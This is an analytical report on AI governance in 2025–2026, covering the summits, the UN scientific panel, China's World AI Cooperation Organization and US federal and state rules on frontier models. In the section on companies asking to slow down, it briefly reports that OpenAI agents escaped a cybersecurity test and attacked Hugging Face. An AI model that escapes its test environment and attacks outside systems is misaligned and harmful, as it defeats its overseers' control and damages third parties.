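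Kratsios also argued against focusing on safety. In his view, concentrating on "speculative risks" entrenches the largest companies and keeps poor countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was held back by fear for decades. He argued that AI governance should be local because it must serve the needs of particular people.

Local rules can work for a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's credit scoring, but they work less well for dangers that arise before a frontier model reaches a country. Kenya can regulate how its hospitals use an American model, but it cannot inspect that model during training in California or make the developer delay its release. If every government regulates only at home, the United States and its companies make most decisions about frontier safety.

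### Chips and cloud services in place of rules

Washington offered other countries technology through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of US companies assemble packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps them with finance and diplomacy. Kratsios contrasted this policy with the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which had put India in a lower tier of chip buyers.

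The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes several additions to the programme:

- The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages.
- A branch of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer agency, will send technical volunteers to help put the systems to use.
- The Treasury is launching a fund at the World Bank, and US agencies such as the Export-Import Bank are offering finance.
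- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will help industry develop standards for secure AI agents.

Only the last of these resembles an AI safety rule. If US companies write the agent standards and build them into exported products, foreign customers will use them without any treaty. That would be the kind of practical leadership US officials had described as winning the race.

Kratsios presented the packages as a route to "real AI sovereignty", because American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyer would own it. He is right that few countries could build everything themselves. A joint report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies reached the same conclusion, but recommended using several suppliers and common standards to limit dependence on any one supplier. A government that owns an American-built data centre can keep its data at home, but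 it will still need new chips and newer models from companies under US jurisdiction.

The State Department had also launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and India joined on the last day of the New Delhi summit. US–China rivalry is a much more direct cause of Pax Silica than of what happened at the summits. China had responded to US chip restrictions with controls on rare earths only months before the launch, and the members wanted to depend less on Chinese suppliers. Pax Silica has no rules on testing models, and membership does not guarantee access to American chips, since the US licensing rule of November 2026 covers sales to Singapore.

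### What the companies did

At Bletchley, developers had discussed letting governments test models for severe risks before release. In New Delhi, US and Indian companies accepted two voluntary commitments on other subjects. One was to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. The other was to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that companies and governments would develop data and benchmarks for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" over tools and methods.

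These tests could improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But their stated aim is to make models work better for more users, which companies want anyway. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Companies had promised in Seoul to set limits on acceptable risk and conditions for withholding a model, but these commitments include neither.

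| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Investment and adoption | Access and development |
| Attendance | About 100 | More than 1,000 | About 300,000, including the public |
| United States | Agreed | Declined | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Agreed | Declined | Endorsed |
| China | Agreed | Signed | Endorsed |
| Companies' part | Talks on testing before release | New products and investment | Usage statistics, multilingual tests and investment |

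Investment drew more attention than the commitments. Fortune (2026) put the total at $200 billion and judged the week "thinner on binding commitments".

Chinese companies were nearly absent from the New Delhi summit, although their government endorsed the declaration. US–China rivalry is one possible reason. Others are that the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, and that India has its own disputes with China and has banned many Chinese apps since 2020.

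### Why safety lost its place

The timing suggests that the hosts' own aims mattered most. Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when the Paris summit opened, too late for his administration to have chosen the summit's name or themes. France wanted investment. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, wanted a meeting for countries that mainly use AI and fear being excluded from its benefits. Both had more to gain from attracting American AI companies than from discussing how to restrain their models. A larger guest list also favoured subjects that concerned everyone, because few of the invited countries had a frontier developer to regulate.

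The change of US administration explains the refusal to sign in Paris better than it explains the agenda's shift away from safety. The Biden administration, which had founded a safety institute and supported the Bletchley summit, might have resisted that shift. Britain, the other main sponsor of the original agenda, dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own institute days after Paris.

Rivalry between the United States and China had a weaker direct effect. China accepted the text at both summits, and the United States still joined the New Delhi Declaration, so it was not rejecting whatever Beijing signed. The indirect effect was probably larger. Fortune reports that many participants in New Delhi wanted to keep a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits of AI. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, told NBC News, in *India’s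 AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that India was rejecting the idea of a two-country race more confidently than any other country. Fear of dependence on the two rivals gave middle powers a reason to use the summits to seek a share of the technology.

Specialists kept working on safety. In New Delhi, Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act once a model crosses them. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere. Switzerland nevertheless plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

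## The United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States led the first United Nations resolution on AI two years before Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, adopted it on 21 March 2024. It adopted a second, led by China, on 1 July. Both are non-binding and exclude military AI.

### The two resolutions of 2024

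The American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers both safety and development. It encourages states to promote testing for risks before deployment, ways for users to report incidents, and stronger physical security for AI systems. It also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Agreement on the resolution took nearly four months. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) presents it as part of President Biden's effort to restore American leadership at the UN.

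China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), aims to help poorer countries get the skills, equipment and money to use AI and build their own. It recommends training courses, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The preamble says AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, but none of the 15 numbered paragraphs covers testing models or reporting incidents.

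The two texts still have a good deal in common. Both begin by resolving to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides", and the Chinese resolution repeats the American one's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Shortly after the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

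The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. China was among 123 co-sponsors of the US resolution in March, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described as a rare diplomatic victory for the United States. China's own resolution had more than 140 sponsors. The early list of sponsors in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) contains no Western country, but Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States had joined by the time of adoption.

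Each government could easily support the other's resolution, since it would have been awkward for Washington to oppose help for poor countries or for Beijing to oppose safe AI. At this stage, the rivalry led to two Assembly resolutions because each power wanted to lead one, but it did not prevent agreement on either.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

That September, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on its governance. Settling the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly adopted them by consensus on 26 August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

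The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China together can usually supply no more than four. The panel reviews existing research in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

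The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Neither body can issue a rule, inspect a model or demand information from a company. Their secretariat has to work within existing UN resources.

On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 proposed panel members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia, according to the Inquirer.

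The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

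That last reason is explicitly about rivalry. The panel is not allowed even to recommend policies, so the criticism that it would regulate AI does not fit. A stronger objection is that its findings could later become the basis for regulation, much as reports on climate science have informed climate agreements.

US hostility to UN programmes in general explains at least as much. The United States did not block the panel when the Assembly created it in August 2025. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The text had nothing to do with AI or China, and the American delegate dismissed it as duplicating other UN work.

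Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

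The panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's main findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lag behind. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

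That warning is in tension with the co-chairs' decision to make no policy recommendations, which they thought would politicise the evidence. The decision probably protected the panel's standing with governments that disagree about regulation. But a government that accepts every finding still has to decide for itself how much evidence justifies delaying a model.

In more than 1,500 written submissions received before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and researchers, ranked safety first. This split has little to do with the rivalry between the US and China. A finance minister in a country without a large data centre already faces a shortage of computers and trained staff, and may see loss of control over a frontier model as someone else's problem.

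The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Countries remain divided by their access to infrastructure, computing power and skills.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

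None of these commits a government to test frontier models or to stop a dangerous release. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities among governments. The Dialogue is not guaranteed to continue after that, but the Assembly can decide to extend it when it conducts a review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

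### From a Chinese initiative to an organisation

China supported the UN bodies while building an organisation of its own. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. Wong and Fedasiuk list two later documents, a 2024 plan on capacity-building and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The action plan calls for laboratories, safety assessments and shared datasets. Over these two years China moved from principles to practical programmes, and then to an organisation to run them.

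Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. According to CGTN (2026), the stated reasons were to practise multilateralism and to answer calls from the Global South (developing countries) to narrow the gap in access to AI. Xi promoted the idea again at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so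 that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

These are aims, and Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, mentions no authority to inspect models, set binding standards or penalise members. A lack of such powers would fit China's emphasis on national sovereignty, and it makes joining easier.

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Agreement signed in July 2026 |
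| Participants | 40 experts | Governments, companies and civil society | 29 states at signing, reportedly 38 by November |
| Main work | Annual scientific report | Annual meeting and summary | Cooperation and capacity-building |
| United States | Voted against appointing the members | Sent a senior adviser | Did not sign |
| China | Voted for appointing the members | Supported its creation | Founder and host |

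*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the original signatories. The others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* gives a full list. Supercar Blondie is an unusual source for treaty news, but its list matches Stan's regional totals.

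No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. India didn't either, although the other three founders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, did. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also did not sign. Most of the middle powers with substantial AI industries, or money to invest in them, are therefore absent.

Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing. A ministry spokesperson reportedly said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, so few if any others had probably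 done so by then. Xi had announced in July that the organisation existed, but in November his government was still promising to get it physically running.

### What developing countries get

In July 2026, Xi offered training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres to regional groups in South-East Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The training is cheap for China to provide and useful to ministries with few AI specialists, but it doesn't supply the chips that graduates would need.

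China was already selling infrastructure on a larger scale. Wong and Fedasiuk report that since 2017, Chinese state and private firms have made investments or signed contracts worth more than $22 billion for digital projects in 106 countries. That averages about $200 million per country over roughly nine years. The projects include telecom networks, urban surveillance systems and equipment that could support AI.

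Open-weight models may matter more than either organization. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a university in Nairobi can run the model on its own machines and adapt it to Swahili without sending its data abroad. The university would still have a working copy if relations with China deteriorated. Most of the leading American models are available only through services that their developers or the US government can cut off.

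Participants at a Brookings forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through its diplomacy. Some said firms were combining Chinese and American models, or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. Wong and Fedasiuk also call Chinese open-weight models "increasingly popular" in global markets.

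These are judgements rather than measurements of uptake. Uptake is hard to measure because anyone can copy a model and run it without telling the developer. Download counts don't solve this, because one company may download a model a hundred times for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

Chinese companies may also become less open with their models. The Brookings participants noticed that, under commercial pressure, companies were moving towards "staged releases", in which a company opens some models and holds others back for a time. A developing country that builds its services on free Chinese models has no guarantee that the next version will be free.

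For safety, the most useful part of China's offer, its downloadable models, is also the hardest to govern, because neither Beijing nor WAICO can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, took a step towards shared testing by inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Shared tests could help buyers choose between models, but they would not oblige a developer to withhold one that failed.

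### Whether China now leads

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the United States' absence gives China influence over rules that will later affect American companies. They expect this influence to spread mainly through products. A government that has Huawei equipment in its data centre and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to adopt Chinese-style rules too. An American company would then have to build a special version of its model for that market, accept censorship or leave. Google faced much the same choice over its search engine in China and withdrew in 2010.

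China is also active in the bodies that write technical standards. Its government reported filing 505 proposals with two international standards organisations in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that some of these may have been filed to maximise volume, and that Chinese engagement in AI governance may be "more performative than substantive", but they think China still gains diplomatically.

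Their argument is plausible as a forecast, but the evidence so far is thin. Their closest examples of exported rules are joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, two of China's closest partners, and translations of Chinese standards for South-East Asian governments. They name no country that has copied China's requirement to register models or to audit training data for forbidden content, and a country can buy Huawei equipment without adopting Chinese law.

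Membership numbers do not show a clear Chinese lead either. Three weeks before the signing in Shanghai, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that summit and then signed the WAICO agreement. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, thinks most developing countries want affordable AI and the freedom to deal with both powers. Kazakhstan's choices fit that view better than the idea of two closed camps.

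The Brookings participants were harsher about WAICO, describing it as closer to an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had taken part; more than a third of the original signatories are African. The lack of commitments is the more serious criticism, because countries can join for training and goodwill without accepting any Chinese rules.

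China does lead the agenda on one subject, the unequal distribution of AI. Its 2024 resolution attracted more sponsors than the American one, and governments ranked this subject first ahead of the Geneva meeting. But China did not create the demand to address it, and other countries led much of the UN process. Spain and Costa Rica guided the negotiations on the panel and the Dialogue, and Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Geneva meeting.

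The case for Chinese leadership is much weaker on rules for frontier AI. WAICO cannot bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because the United States is not a member. Of the 29 original signatories, only China had a model on Stanford's list of notable models for 2025. China can already regulate Alibaba and DeepSeek under domestic law, so WAICO gives it no new power over them. The other members could together refuse to admit an unsafe American model, but they could not stop an American company from developing it.

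These bodies could still matter. Governments can make a model's sale depend on testing, and several large markets acting together would have more influence than one. But even the EU's code drew mainly on American companies' existing practices, and WAICO's members would start with a smaller market and no comparable law.

American participation would probably have changed wording more than company behaviour. In 2024 the United States used its position to get pre-deployment testing into a General Assembly resolution, but the resolution did not require anyone to carry out tests. Staying away could matter more if UN members later try to turn the panel's findings into standards, because American diplomats would have less influence over texts that their own companies might have to follow abroad.

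### The companies' place at the table

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and spoke in Shanghai the next day. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Beijing could present these remarks as UN approval, though his demand that every nation have a seat applies to Chinese influence as much as to American influence.

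Meanwhile, the UN was giving companies more seats. Two weeks earlier, its telecommunications agency had helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and company executives. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all have a representative. The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are offline, which could also bring the companies new customers.

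Company leaders also met heads of government at the G7 summit in June, where France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they warned the council about the risks of AI.

The briefings put two American executives, neither of whom had a vote, before the UN body responsible for international peace and security to discuss a technology that their own companies were building. Diplomats had good reason to hear them, since developers know things about unreleased models that governments may not. Without that knowledge, however, it is hard for diplomats to judge whether a company's warning is complete, or whether a rule it recommends would mainly burden its competitors. The scientific panel could help in principle,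 but it reviews existing research and has no right to see a company's internal tests.

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. At the Brookings forum in July, participants doubted that the UN would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes a serious incident.

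## The China argument in US lawmaking on AI

The United States has rejected global rules and written few of its own. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Politicians and companies who opposed such a law often argued that regulation would let China win. This argument failed to persuade the Senate to override state laws in 2025, but it helped shorten a review period in a presidential order in 2026.

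### From the repeal to the AI Action Plan

Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs. China had little to do with the repeal, which the 2024 Republican platform had promised on the grounds that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, but most policymakers in Washington noticed only a week later, when American technology shares fell. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order that made it US policy to enhance American dominance in AI.

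The China argument became central in March, when companies sent the White House suggestions for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give developers relief from state laws. Without that relief, it argued, China might benefit from "American AI companies having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". OpenAI also wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lacked that right. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

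Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. It asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks, and better protection against theft from AI laboratories.

The Action Plan of 23 July 2025 included something for both sides. Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was also to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the plan recommended research into how models work and how to control them. None of these measures was binding on developers. According to Stanford HAI, the three accompanying executive orders dealt with data centres, exports and government procurement.

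### What companies told Congress

Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his public position on licensing AI models. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate committee that a new federal agency license the most capable models and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". All four witnesses at the hearing came from companies.

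Companies have become much more prominent at congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI-related witnesses in 2025, up from 5 in 2017, and put industry's share at 37%, up from 13%. The 13% can't be a share of five people, so the starting figure is doubtful. But industry was the largest group in 2025, with about 38 witnesses, while academics made up 15%. The count does not show what the witnesses asked for, and companies often asked for opposite things.

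Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because American states might produce "50 new regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written in the New York Times that June that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was "far too blunt an instrument", and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund an election spending group that had more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

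Trade associations also made an economic case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, it would mainly concern how quickly American businesses adopt AI, which has little bearing on whether US developers such as OpenAI stay ahead of Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

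### Attempts to override state laws

The first serious attempt to stop states from regulating AI was a ten-year moratorium, which Republicans attached to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, with nearly all of the Republican majority in favour of removal. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and many senators wanted states to keep the power to pass such laws.

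Trump tried again that November, calling in a post for "one Federal Standard" and warning that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, 2025). He also complained that states were trying to make AI "woke". The same week, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Congress left that language out of the annual defence bill.

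| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Similar language for the defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a federal law | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Proposed for comment |
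| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | Sponsor is rewriting it to protect stronger state laws |

Executive Order 14365 required the Justice Department to set up a task force devoted to challenging state AI rules in court. It also made any state with "onerous" rules ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House then proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, as summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

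One state, Colorado, did retreat, though not on a law about frontier models. Its 2024 law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case (Pillsbury, 2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

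### What the state frontier laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and asked for federal rules instead. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

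A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before releasing it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house. The law protects employees who disclose such dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

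New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

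These laws turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties without letting officials block a model's release. The China argument may have helped make them this mild, but the companies also had a lot of local influence, because California would lose jobs and tax revenue if developers moved to Texas.

### The June 2026 order

The China argument had its clearest effect on the federal order on pre-release access to AI models. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026 but called off the event. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS). According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he had reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

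Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. The main change cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Trump thus publicly cited China as his reason for shortening a voluntary review by two months.

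The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and public release can come later. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

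The administration opposed regulation but still wanted some review. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington and Brussels since its launch in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order describes the policy as a way to harden American systems against external threats and protect American technology from theft, so rivalry was a reason for the review as well as the reason for shortening it.

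Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order is voluntary in form but creates a good deal of government machinery. Outsiders can't easily judge how that machinery works. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, which the government was keeping confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The administration can also restrict models without the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, it used other powers to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

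### Companies ask to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This position was very different from Altman's testimony in 2025, although the company had consistently preferred federal rules to state ones. A federal law could also spare it from following different laws in California and New York.

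Three days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

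If American companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but Chinese developers could still catch up. In an essay that January, Amodei had argued that chip controls could slow authoritarian countries enough to let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. This would make export controls a condition for safety rules in the United States. Beijing would also be asked to cooperate with a plan that depends on keeping China behind.

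The next day, Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Later in September, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

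Sacks had described a much closer race in June 2025. He put Chinese models "maybe" three to six months behind and argued against regulation at the same event, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. The two men spoke more than a year apart, so both could have been right. But if a small lead is a reason for the United States to avoid rules, a large lead should leave room for some. Trump's policy hardly changed with his estimate of the lead, which suggests that the policy did not depend on it.

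### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, were not among the six companies.

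Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

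The last two layers go further than the 2023 pledges, which included testing by outside experts but no audit of a company's controls. However, each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The auditors report to the board committee, and the four layers don't give the government or the public a right to see the findings. The layers also don't specify when a company should stop training or withhold a model.

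The signatories accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If they meant it, Congress could start from steps that six leading companies had already endorsed.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines worries about electricity bills with worries about frontier models, so it is unclear whether voters gave Congress a mandate for safety rules.

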